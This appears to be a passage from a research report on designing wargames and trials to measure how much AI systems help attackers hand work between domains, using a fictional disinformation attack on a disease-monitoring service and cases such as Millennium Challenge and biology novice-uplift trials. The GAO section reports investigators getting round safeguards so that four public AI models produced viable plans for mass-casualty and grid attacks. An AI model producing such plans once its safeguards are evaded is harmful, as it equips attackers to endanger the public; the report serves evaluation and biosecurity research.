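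Some related exercises are more open. The NATO Energy Security Centre of Excellence (2026) published an account of a tabletop exercise on hybrid threats to Arctic energy, held in Sweden in November 2025. NATO's published report on a 2025 exercise in Bulgaria has sections on hybrid challenges and evaluation. Exercises in this field can therefore be reported publicly, though secrecy is harder to avoid when players practise how the alliance would decide to respond to an attack.

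### The Bydgoszcz simulation

The Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) opened in Bydgoszcz in February 2025 as the first joint NATO-Ukraine organisation in NATO's command structure. According to JATEC's *About the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre*, its task is to turn experience from Russia's war against Ukraine into recommendations and training.

In late May 2026, JATEC announced a seminar for the following week, built around a digital game called Cohesion. According to Ukrinform's *NATO – Ukraine JATEC to hold training on countering Russian PsyOps*, a red team and a blue team would try to influence a green team playing a neutral audience, and the scores would show which had more influence. On 7 June, the Financial Times' *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation* reported on a three-day simulation that was almost certainly the same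 event.

Ukrainian officials played Karti, an authoritarian state that claims the territory of its neighbour Perantsa. The three scenarios were a blackout caused by a cyberattack from Karti, a major flood, and hackers taking over the banking system. In each, the Karti team filled simulated social media with AI-generated messages that blamed the crisis on government incompetence and corruption, and offered help. The Perantsa team appealed for national unity and warned against looting. A panel of judges, including academics and disinformation specialists, found that Karti had narrowly lost two of the scenarios.

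The teams competed over public opinion. FDD, whose commentary calls for more training of this kind, writes that the NATO teams successfully defended critical infrastructure in two of the three scenarios. The Financial Times account doesn't support that, because the players were competing with messages after the blackout had already happened. FDD also writes that Karti caused the flood, while the newspaper attributes only the blackout to it. The exercise didn't test whether the grid itself would hold. That same spring, the director of Poland's National Institute of Telecommunications said of the country's resilience to a coordinated attack, "We haven't tested it in practice", according to gov.pl's *Will Poland survive a coordinated attack?* (2026).

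Even so, the simulation comes closer than the other NATO and EU exercises to testing attackers at a handoff. The Karti team had to turn a technical failure into a story the public would accept, much as the attackers in the fictional disease-monitoring case have to turn an odd set of data into a rumour. The organisers supplied the blackout rather than making the team cause it. They could have given the same blackout to several teams, some with an AI system and some without, and measured the difference in the audience's opinions.

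The event had only one team of attackers, and it used AI. Yvonne Rötter, a German lieutenant colonel whose country's military funded the event, said that the Ukrainians were faster, more creative and better at using AI. They also had years of experience of Russian propaganda, so nobody can tell how much the AI contributed. Alexandru Fotescu, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, said that people are far more emotional in wartime than in a game. Role-players might therefore resist a rumour that would spread quickly among families without heating.

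Rötter thought Karti might have lost because it failed to keep to a few core messages. A Ukrainian participant disagreed, saying that Russia changes its core messages every day. If the participant is right, judges who reward consistency could mark down realistic propaganda, and an AI system might score well just by writing consistent messages. The green team's opinions would be a better guide than the judges' ideas about good communication, if the organisers recorded those opinions before and after each message.

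### Recognising a campaign

In real life, it is often unclear whether events are connected. A report quoted by Resilience Media argues that dozens of acts of sabotage, arson, cyberattacks and drone flights in Poland are "not isolated incidents". Analysts can argue for years about such a claim. The organisers of an exercise write the campaign themselves, so they can check the players' answers straight away.

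To test players fairly, exercises also need to include events that have nothing to do with the campaign. Suppose players receive ten reports over two days, six from the campaign and four from ordinary accidents and crimes. One team links all ten, so it finds the whole campaign but is wrong about all four unrelated events. A second team links four of the six campaign events and one of the four unrelated ones. If organisers scored only the campaign events, the first team would win by 100% to 67%. If they also subtract the share of unrelated events wrongly linked, the first team scores zero (100% minus 100%) and the second about 42 points (67% minus 25%).

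Recognition involves more than linking events, and organisers should score each part separately.

| Question for the players | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Are these events connected? | Correct links minus false links |
| Who is responsible? | The probability that players give to the real culprit |
| Do the organisations agree? | The gap between their answers at the same hour |
| Did they realise in time? | Hours from the decisive clue to the first message that links the events |

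The third row measures shared awareness. In the disease-monitoring case, network staff may know about the intrusion, epidemiologists about the strange data and press officers about the rumour. If the network staff put the chance of a campaign at 90% and the epidemiologists put it at 10%, the average of 50% hides the fact that one group is convinced and the other is about to publish false figures. Cyber Coalition, another NATO exercise, is well suited to studying this because it has no winner and is meant to have countries help each other. In 2025, more than 1,000 of its participants worked from their own desks around the world, according to The Record.

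Much of this would take little extra work. In 2017 the players had to copy every official message to the control cell, which kept a log. They were also asked to justify their requests for information on the request form, and these justifications should reveal what they suspected at the time. From these records, the organisers could have reconstructed when each institution first connected the cyberattacks with the shipping companies. The instructions mention statistics on message traffic and the participants' own reports, but no analysis of this kind.

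### Scoring the attackers' coordination

To assess an AI system, organisers would instead have to judge whether the attackers' work in different domains fitted together. The defenders' recognition score alone isn't enough for this. Defenders may miss a campaign because the attackers hid the connections well, or because there were hardly any connections to find.

A better method would be to swap parts between groups. Several groups of attackers plan an attack on the same fictional disease-monitoring service, and each produces a set of false data and a rumour. Judges who don't know which group made what then rate how persuasive the original pairs are, along with mixed pairs that combine one group's data with another group's rumour. If a group's original pair is no more persuasive than the mixed ones, its two specialists could have done as well working separately.

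Suppose the original pairs from groups with the AI system score 8 out of 10 on average, and mixed pairs made from the same groups' parts score 5, so coordination has added three points. If it adds only one point for groups without the system, the AI appears to have helped the specialists fit their work together. If the AI raises the scores of original and mixed pairs by the same amount, it has improved the data or the rumours but has done little for the handoff between them.

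The swap would underrate attacks that rely on vague rumours. A rumour that the government is hiding something fits almost any data, so coordination adds nothing to it, but it may still frighten people. Organisers would therefore have to report both how persuasive each pair was and how much of that came from coordination.

The recognition score would still be a useful measure of concealment. An AI system that writes both the notes in the false data and the posts about them might use similar phrasing in both, which would help an analyst connect the two. Closely coordinated parts of an attack could therefore be easier to trace to one group, so the attackers the AI system helped most at the handoff might also be caught first.

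## Which exercise format suits which question?

The four main formats for a joint exercise are the seminar game, the matrix game, the scripted exercise and free play. They differ mainly in adjudication, which means deciding whether a player's action works. In seminar and matrix games, people judge what would happen, so the results mostly reflect their opinions about the AI system. Finding out what the system can do requires attackers to use it and someone to check what they produce.

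### How the four formats run

A seminar game is a guided discussion, often among experts. In *Different Wargames for Different Purposes*, Selway (2025) places it one step above a "BOGSAT" (a bunch of guys sitting around talking) because the players make decisions and somebody works out the consequences. In the fictional attack on a disease-monitoring service, the facilitator would ask the attackers' side for its next step, let the specialists discuss it and announce a result, which would be the starting point for the next decision.

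Umpires in the original Prussian wargame of 1824 applied detailed rules, but these were slow, and after 1870 umpires increasingly relied on their own experience. Wargame Developments (2019), a group of wargame designers, defends this practice, arguing that written rules merely replace the umpire's judgement with that of a rule writer who is not in the room. This is a fair point, but written rules at least treat two teams alike, which matters more in a test of an AI system than in a hobby game.

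The matrix game, which the designer Chris Engle published in 1992, gives the discussion a fixed order. One player proposes an action and gives reasons why it would succeed. The other players give reasons why it would fail, the facilitator decides how much each reason counts, and a roll of the dice determines whether the action succeeds. A successful action becomes a fact that later arguments can build on. Players may propose only one action per turn, so they reveal what they consider most urgent.

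In a scripted exercise, each inject arrives regardless of how the players responded to the last one, so the planners have decided the outcomes before anyone plays. They also decide how much to tell the players in advance, as TOPOFF's organisers did when they moved from no-notice to announced play. Software has made scripts more flexible. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that releases injects at set times or when a team completes a task, and that can branch the story according to the team's choices. Designers find such scripts difficult to write because they have to plan for teams that never take an expected action.

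In free play, the organisers set the starting situation but not the outcome. Two or more sides choose their own moves, usually knowing only what they could know in reality. An umpire, a rule book or a computer model determines what happens when those moves interact.

### One turn of a matrix game

Suppose the attackers have already planted false outbreak data at the monitoring service. The attackers' player argues that the national press will report a hidden outbreak within a week, because the service's own figures seem to confirm the story and because the service never explained an earlier mistake. The service's player objects that any reporter could phone a hospital and learn that the wards are quiet. The facilitator accepts the two reasons and the objection as equally strong, which leaves one net reason in favour.

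Under the rules of *Kazhdyy Gorod*, an introductory matrix game about unrest in a fictional city, the player now rolls two dice. If the reasons for and against balance, she needs 7 or more, which 21 of the 36 possible rolls achieve. Each net reason in favour adds one to her score, so here a roll of 6 is enough. If the facilitator accepted two more objections from other players, there would be one net reason against, and she would need an 8.

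| Balance of reasons | Roll needed | Successful rolls out of 36 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One net reason against | 8 or more | 15 | 42% |
| Even | 7 or more | 21 | 58% |
| One net reason in favour | 6 or more | 26 | 72% |

The game's designer set the starting chance above half to keep the story moving, and none of these percentages are based on how rumours spread. *Kazhdyy Gorod* also offers a version with three dice and a target of 10, and gives the chance of success as 50% when it is 62.5%. Players could easily miss the error because they have no real rumours to check the odds against.

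If the attackers' player adds that an AI system wrote the rumour, and the facilitator accepts this as a reason, an even chance in the table rises from 58% to 72%. It would rise by the same amount for any model the players believed to be good, including one that writes badly. With three independent handoffs, one such reason at each would raise the chance of completing the chain from 20% to 38%. This apparent near doubling of the risk comes entirely from the dice rule and the players' belief that AI helps.

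The players' reasons are more useful than the odds. If the players disagree about whether the AI system could write a convincing story, the organisers can have it write one and show it to journalists. *Matrix Game SWOT Analysis* (2016) lists low cost and suitability for several domains among the format's advantages, but warns that it is "not quantitative" and needs players who are good with words. An eloquent player could therefore win a point against a quieter specialist who has better evidence.

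### Free play in Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran a $250 million exercise with 13,500 personnel to test new ideas for fast, high-technology warfare. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reconstructs the events from interviews with most of the senior officials involved. A blue side of 350 people represented the American forces of 2007, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the 90 people on the red side, who played a hostile state. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, had announced that the exercise was free play and that the red side could win.

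Blue opened with an ultimatum whose terms included surrender. Van Riper expected an invasion, so he attacked first, and by Zenko's count he sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, within minutes. Blue had missed several warnings. According to Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), about two-thirds of the attack aircraft had flown a rehearsal the day before, and Blue did not react. Blue's analysts had also noted that the enemy seemed to be training for a simultaneous strike on an important ship. In a scripted exercise, a planner would have had to think of the attack first, and Blue's failure to expect it might never have been discovered.

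Kernan then had the control cell refloat the ships, because troops were waiting to make a live landing. The control cell forbade the red side to shoot at certain transport aircraft and told it to place its air defences in the open. Van Riper stepped down as commander after six days. He reports that from 29 July the exercise director gave instructions to the red forces directly. The organisers had the red forces on two of four defended islands surrender because Blue lacked the strength to attack all four, and they gave Blue the red commander's location every day when it couldn't find him. Van Riper found it hard to see how any scripted event could be used to assess the new ideas.

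Kernan gave the organisers' side at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He thought Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. The opponent could think freely, but the organisers had some of the transport aircraft for only 36 hours and couldn't wait for simulated chemical weapons to disperse. Kernan also questioned the naval losses, because the simulation copied the positions of the real ships, which had to use training lanes close to the shore. The navy would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some simulated ship defences because they were firing at civilian traffic. Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the result, but wished he hadn't used the words "free play".

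The losses are poor evidence of how a real fleet would have fared. According to Van Riper's report, another fault in the simulation stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A naval expert found that removing all those hits would have saved only one ship, but he did not correct for the ships' unrealistic positions. Blue's failure to anticipate the attack is a more reliable finding because it doesn't depend on how the computer calculated the damage.

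Kernan's constraints justified refloating the ships, since thousands of people would otherwise have had little to do, but they didn't justify counting what followed as support for the new ideas. An experiment needs an opponent who can prove the idea wrong, arguably more than a training exercise does. In U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the organisers call the experiment the "most extensive and realistic assessment" of their concepts to date. Yet in a passage that Zenko quotes, they acknowledge limiting the red side's free play until "the end state was scripted".

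Millennium Challenge also had to both train live troops on a fixed timetable and test ideas, and these purposes conflicted. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) quotes advice from 1966 that a game should aim mainly to give commanders either experience in making decisions or information for making them.

Umpires faced pressure long before this case. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) describes a Japanese game in which the umpires cancelled the sinking of several aircraft carriers to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle. In an exercise on an AI system, the developer might be paying the organisers and hoping for a reassuring result, so the organisers should write down before play when the control cell may intervene. If the attackers wreck the scenario on the first morning, the control cell can record that as a result, reset the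 scenario openly and treat the rest as a separate run.

### Bringing in the AI system and a control group

A real AI system is most useful in free play, where the attackers can turn to it whenever they get stuck. In a seminar or matrix game it is normally the subject of expert judgement. Players could use a real model to prepare their arguments, but that would mainly test whether the model can persuade a facilitator. Most scripted exercises involve no real AI system. (A model can also replace a player or an umpire, which raises separate problems.)

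Scripts are much more useful for assessing AI if the organisers fix the task and leave the outcome open. For example, every team of attackers could receive the same false outbreak data and have three hours to turn them into a story for the public. A panel would then judge the stories.

The organisers could add a control group by pairing teams of similar skill and tossing a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the AI system. The other team would have the same briefing, time and internet search. Neither the control cell nor the judges should know which teams have the AI system. This design works well with a fixed task. In free play, one team may spend the day on the rumour while another finds a way to do without it, so the organisers can compare how far the teams got but not how well they handled each handoff.

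A control group helps less in the discussion formats. If a matrix-game facilitator knows which players have the AI system, the facilitator may give those players better odds out of faith in the system. Even if the facilitator doesn't know, the comparison shows only which players argued better. Comparing two seminar panels, only one of which has tried the model, would show how experience with it changes experts' opinions, which could be worth knowing but doesn't measure uplift.

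### How reliable are tabletop results?

A tabletop exercise is reliable if another group of similar players and a different facilitator would produce similar results. There is little direct evidence on whether tabletops meet this standard, and the UK Ministry of Defence lists "limited repeatability" among the characteristics of wargaming. RAND's players showed the same preferences in all four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, which is some evidence that broad findings about decisions can be repeated, though the same institute organised every run.

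Numerical results are less reliable. In the matrix game, one facilitator might count one more reason for the rumour than against it, while another counts one more against, so the same discussion would produce odds of 72% or 42%. Organisers could measure this disagreement by having two facilitators separately score the same recorded arguments. Players' own verdicts are a poor substitute. Mouat (2025), who heads the UK's defence wargaming school, warns that players tend to think a game was good if they won and bad if they lost.

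Automatic recording gives assessors better evidence than feedback forms. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský et al., 2026) studied 76 learners in 23 teams across five tabletop exercises. The teams acted as security staff responding to simulated incidents, while software logged every email and tool use. The researchers trained a statistical model on most of the teams and tested whether it could predict which tasks the remaining teams had completed. With both the text and the activity logs, the model scored about 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

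Three people also classified the emails by how demanding the thinking in them was. Their agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Their classifications alone predicted success hardly better than guessing, so the automatic records contained information about performance that the classifications didn't. But the records were incomplete, because the software didn't record what team members said to each other, and teams completed some simple tasks without sending any email.

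The study shows that records of behaviour can predict success within an exercise, but not that a team would do equally well in a second exercise or a real incident. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between teams accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in task completion, so assessors should give each team several tasks before drawing conclusions about it.

Repeating an exercise has become easier. The platform that Vykopal and colleagues used can run the same scenario for up to 100 teams at once. Between October 2024 and March 2026 they held 25 exercises with 743 participants. Eleven of these exercises dealt with the loss of a mobile device and needed no instructor. They drew their lessons from questionnaires and discussions among instructors, which are useful for improving a course. Testing reliability would require checking whether similar groups got similar results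 on the same scenario.

### Matching the format to the purpose

| Purpose | Most suitable format | Role of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unforeseen pathways | Free play | Tool of some attacking teams |
| Estimating probabilities | Matrix game for beliefs, repeated trials for success rates | Subject of judgement, then tool |
| Comparing models | Scripted tasks with open outcomes | Tool, with a different model for each group |
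| Training officials | Scripted exercise | None needed |

Free play suits the search for unforeseen pathways because attackers can depart from the organisers' plan for the attack. Some teams should work without the AI system, since a pathway that they also find is not evidence of uplift. If free play costs too much, a matrix game is a reasonable substitute because players can argue about anything relevant to the scenario, but the facilitator may reject a strange idea that would have worked.

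To estimate a probability, organisers should ask each expert for a percentage privately before the discussion, so that the most persuasive speaker doesn't sway everyone. Rolling dice afterwards only adds randomness to an estimate they already have. Measuring an actual success rate requires many attempts at the same task.

Comparing models requires the most control. Selway expects broad, qualitative results from free play and more detailed, comparative ones from games with rigid rules. CICDE's *Wargaming Handbook*, from the French armed forces' doctrine centre, recommends testing a concept with rigid rules and realistic data, which remove the need for an umpire's judgement. This advice is hard to follow completely for a multi-domain attack, because nobody has the data to write a rule for how the public reacts to a false outbreak. The organisers can still keep the task, time limit and marking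 standard the same for every model, and have a panel decide the public's reaction without knowing which model a team used.

A scripted exercise is better for officials who need practice, because it guarantees that the press officer gets a difficult call and the epidemiologist sees strange data, regardless of what a real AI system could have done.

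## Can experts stand in for attackers who lack expertise?

Specialists who play the attackers in a multi-domain exercise are reasonable stand-ins for attackers with similar training, but poor ones for attackers without it. Specialists can't forget what they know, and they tend to misjudge what novices can do. Organisers who worry about novices using an AI system therefore need real novices among the players, and they should write down which attackers they have in mind before they recruit anyone.

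### How expertise leaks into a test

Suppose organisers are worried about three people who can break into the fictional disease-monitoring service's network but know no epidemiology. To keep play moving, the organisers add an epidemiologist to the red team and ask her to pretend to know nothing about outbreaks. The AI system produces false data with a mistake that any epidemiologist would notice. She notices the mistake and asks for another version, which is believable. She has stated no facts about epidemiology, and the log records only two requests. The three intruders would have used the first version and failed at the handoff.

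Using experts in place of novices can distort the measured uplift in either direction. Say the AI system raises the rate at which novices complete the handoff from 10% to 40%, and the rate for epidemiologists from 85% to 90%. An exercise with epidemiologists would show a gain of 5 percentage points, when the gain for novices is 30. But if the system makes many mistakes, perhaps only people who can spot them will benefit. Novices might stay at 10% with or without the system while trained biologists rise from 40% to 80%, and an exercise with biologists would then greatly exaggerate the danger from novices.

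Specialists may also overlook crude methods. An epidemiologist would probably try to produce data that would convince other epidemiologists, while a novice might skip the data and tell a newspaper that the service is hiding an outbreak. If only epidemiologists take part, the organisers could miss the attack a real group would choose.

### How well experts judge novices

The "curse of knowledge" is the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how many others know it. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, studied how this bias develops as people learn. In the first of their four experiments, 131 students went through 40 trivia questions three times, answering each question, learning the correct answer and estimating what percentage of untrained people would know it. Another 100 students had already answered the questions without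 training, so the researchers could check the estimates.

By the third round, the students' average estimate was less accurate than in the first, and they were worse at telling which questions novices would find hard. Both effects were fairly small. The second is more worrying for a joint exercise, because organisers may ask specialists which handoffs would stop a novice.

Telling specialists to ignore their knowledge probably won't help much. Tullis and Feder cite earlier studies in which neither warnings nor financial incentives reduced the bias. In their own experiments, getting people to rely less on their knowledge did not make the estimates more accurate. They think people who have learned an answer no longer have good clues to how hard the question is for others.

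There is similar evidence about specialists predicting the results of laboratory work, which is very different from answering trivia questions. In 2025 Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI-driven biology, ran a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices in each group would complete the three core tasks. The forecasters were 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

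| Forecasters | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is only modest evidence that subject knowledge makes forecasts worse, though it is better evidence that subject knowledge doesn't make them accurate.

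Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the trial's planners also misjudged which tasks were hard. The planners had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor, but 55% of the participants without AI succeeded. Assembling DNA and producing a virus proved much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. Organisers of a joint exercise who rely only on expert advice to choose which handoffs to test could easily spend their money on the wrong ones.

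### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, a US nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested whether a few capable physicists could design a credible nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The laboratory took great care to keep its own expertise out of the test. Two physicists with new doctorates began work in May 1964, and a third joined them in 1965. None had designed weapons before. They could use any unclassified source, as long as they identified it.

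The physicists worked inside the laboratory, so they could have learned from a colleague's reaction that they were on the right track. The rules therefore required them to put all technical questions to the supervising committee in writing (Frank, 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*). Frank later explained that this prevented leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2025).

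After about three person-years, the physicists submitted a design. One of them later recalled Frank telling them that the weapon, if built, would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's. The laboratory had shown that secrecy alone would not stop a small, talented team from completing a design.

The result applies to far fewer people than it might seem to. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same, because the laboratory selected its staff strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The study also had only one team. The physicists had to assume that any material could be made in any shape, so the study did not test manufacturing or procurement. Making the same assumption in a multi-domain exercise would remove a handoff. When the physicists needed an experiment, senior laboratory staff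 played the technicians who would have carried it out. A small country's own technicians might have given less reliable answers.

Written communication also had drawbacks. Frank notes that the physicists missed the benefit of defending their ideas in front of colleagues. They spent a lot of time wording requests, and early on they held back some questions to avoid looking foolish. But the laboratory ended up with a complete record of the help it had given, which few later exercises have had.

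The experiment is also an example of specialists passing over a cruder method. The physicists believed they could have finished a simpler type of weapon much sooner, but chose a more sophisticated one, partly because it was a more challenging and appealing problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory objected that a real government might care more about quick results than scientific appeal.

### Eligible Receiver 97

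In June 1997 the US Department of Defense held an exercise that limited the attackers' tools rather than their knowledge. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba. According to Hackcurio, a website about hacker culture, the team prepared for months and was allowed to use only equipment anyone could buy. The team compromised the department's networks in four days.

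According to the department's own slides, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, the team only simulated its attacks on power and telephone systems, basing them on public information and an assessment of actual weaknesses. It actually broke into military computers, changed and removed data, and interrupted email, all with commonly available hacking tools.

In *Eligible Receiver 97*, Martelle (2018) found evidence in newly released documents of a further phase of the exercise, in which role-players hijacked a ship and took hostages. These physical attacks apparently used intelligence from the network intrusions. That would have been a handoff between domains, but the documents don't make clear how the handoff worked or who carried it out.

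The exercise led the department to create its first joint cyber command in December 1998, and this command eventually became US Cyber Command. The department was right to take the result seriously, because the red team had shown that an attacker did not need secret tools. But the NSA's specialists knew which common tool to use and presumably what to do when it failed, so the exercise did not show how much skill an attacker needed.

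Some evidence on that question came within a year, in February 1998, when intruders used a well-known software flaw to get into military networks across the United States. The attacks looked coordinated, and officials had to consider whether a hostile state was preparing for a larger operation. The FBI traced them to two 16-year-olds in California, who may have had a foreign mentor. So people with modest skills could manage the intrusion, although they did no damage to systems or data once inside. A rule about tools would have been enough for experts to imitate the teenagers' break-in, but it would not have reproduced their limited activity afterwards.

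### Trials with real novices

Organisers can avoid feigned ignorance by recruiting people who lack the relevant knowledge. Before 2025, most published studies of people using language models in biology tested written plans or the search for information. One of these, RAND's 2024 red-team study, found no significant effect from using models that are now far out of date.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the Scale AI trial that found a fourfold gain in accuracy. This trial gave novices much more time and much better models. The tasks came from eight sets of biology questions and problems, and all could be done on a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did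 one long task each, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

The estimated gain was 4.16 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably favours the novices. In many cases the models alone scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices often failed to draw out the models' best answers or to recognise good ones.

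Active Site ran a trial in a real laboratory, randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

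| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimated effect on a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The main result is inconclusive. For the three core tasks, the interval includes anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI more than doubling it. So few participants succeeded that even a trial of this size was unlikely to detect a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks to estimate the effect on a typical task. This analysis suggests a modest benefit, but it is weaker evidence because they had not planned it in advance. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

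The participants' records partly explain why AI didn't help them more. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

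A joint exercise could produce either pattern, depending on what each handoff requires. In the attack on the disease-monitoring service, the attackers produce data, a story and a forecast, all on a computer, so the fourfold gain is the closer precedent. The laboratory trial is a better guide when a handoff ends with something people have to make by hand. Neither trial covered a complete attack chain. Active Site's participants worked on separate tasks, and for the virus task they received ready-made DNA rather than using their own.

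Both trials used models from mid-2025, which are well behind today's. After learning the laboratory results, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. Most of these forecasters had predicted the first trial's results badly, so repeating the trial would be much more useful than relying on their forecast.

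### The GAO tests

GAO, the congressional auditor, tested current public models in a much faster and simpler way. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) describes covert tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini that spring. Two produced plans for attacks meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for attacks on the electricity grid. Each took less than 12 hours. Safeguards intervened every time, but the investigators got around them.

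The investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable. One expert was the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The investigators had randomly assigned each platform to one of the two scenarios and tested it once. The companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

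GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but is concerned that the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This matters for handoffs because an attacker who has to combine facts from different fields may find each one easily and still not know how they fit together.

But GAO had no group of investigators working without AI, so "weeks or months" is an estimate, and the tests did not measure uplift. GAO made one attempt per platform, so the tests also couldn't show how often an attempt would succeed. They do show that determined users could get harmful plans out of all four platforms that spring. It is less clear how far this applies to novices. GAO says the time needed could vary with the user's experience, and professional investigators may be better than most people at recognising a useful answer. The tests also didn't require anyone to carry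 out a plan, and a bomb squad commander who judges a plan viable may be thinking of what a competent person could do with it.

### Choosing players to match the threat model

Organisers can limit the effect of expertise through rules, recruitment or scoring. One option is to let specialists play but restrict what they contribute. As in the Nth Country Experiment, players could have to give a source for every step, whether a web page, the AI system or their own memory, and judges could then disregard steps that came from memory. This works fairly well for facts and tools but not for judgement, because an expert who silently rejects a bad answer has no source to declare. Such rules therefore suit threat models in which the attackers are well trained but have no secrets or special equipment.

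Another option is to recruit people who are expert in only one domain. A network specialist who has never studied epidemiology doesn't have to pretend to be a novice in it. Such teams suit the threat model that a joint exercise is best placed to examine, in which a competent group lacks one skill the attack requires. This also frees the epidemiologist to evaluate the exercise data rather than take part in the exercise.

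Experts are hard to use as stand-ins for attackers who lack expertise because general research skills carry over to new fields. The Livermore physicists knew very little about explosives when they started, and most of the generalists beat the specialists in Anthropic's first crop-disease exercise. Organisers should give every player a short test on the other domains and turn away anyone who knows too much. But a player with a doctorate in any subject is probably still better at finding and checking information than most real attackers.

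When a threat model concerns people without relevant training, novices should play and experts should score. But the experts' bias can return during scoring, because a virologist who reads a vague plan may fill in the missing step in her head and mark the plan as workable. Active Site avoided this by measuring what participants had made, for example by counting living cells and sequencing DNA. In the disease-monitoring case, the epidemiologist should receive only the finished data, with no explanation from the players, and decide whether she would believe the data.

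The word "novice" also needs a definition. Half of Active Site's participants studied biology or a related science, though few had worked in a laboratory. People from other fields might have done worse, and a criminal with a strong motive might have put in more hours.

A written attacker profile deals with this kind of ambiguity. James Zhang surveyed developers' safety policies and found that developers imagined very different attackers. He proposes describing each attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. He wants evaluators to fix the profile before the test, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. A profile for the disease-monitoring case might specify three people with good network skills, no biology beyond school, £20,000 and six months. Organisers could use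 it to limit time and spending, and readers could see which attackers the result applies to. If expert players don't match the profile, it only documents the mismatch, because it can't remove what they already know.

| Threat model | Who should play the attackers | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups without relevant training | Novices | Experts see only the finished work |
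| Specialists who lack one of the domains | Specialists in the other domains | Test of knowledge before recruitment |
| A trained group without secrets or special equipment | Specialists from neighbouring fields | Written record of sources and outside help |
| A state with experts in every domain | Experts in every domain | Limits on time and money from the profile |

Organisers could run the same handoff with both novices and specialists, giving the AI system to half of each group. This would require more players but would show how much the system makes up for missing expertise. If novices with the system did as well as specialists without it, many more people could attempt the attack. If only the specialists improved, the system would mainly have made existing attackers more effective, and a developer might get more protection from checking who its expert users are than from trying to stop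 every beginner.

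## How can the steps between domains be measured?

A handoff is complete when the specialist or system that receives the work can use it without repairing it. Organisers can test one handoff at a time by giving every team the earlier steps already finished. This takes about a third as many teams as waiting for whole attacks to succeed. Handoffs matter because an AI system that improves only handoffs can make a complete attack several times more likely, and no single-domain test would detect this. Estimating risk from these measurements is harder, since the steps depend on each other and real attackers can try again.

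### When a handoff counts as complete

In the fictional attack on the disease-monitoring service, "usable" means something different at each handoff. The false data pass if an epidemiologist would include them in the service's regular analysis without questioning them. The story passes if ordinary readers can retell it without asking what the anomaly means. The forecast passes if a trader could bet on it without asking which price should move, or when. Organisers need to write these tests down before the exercise starts.

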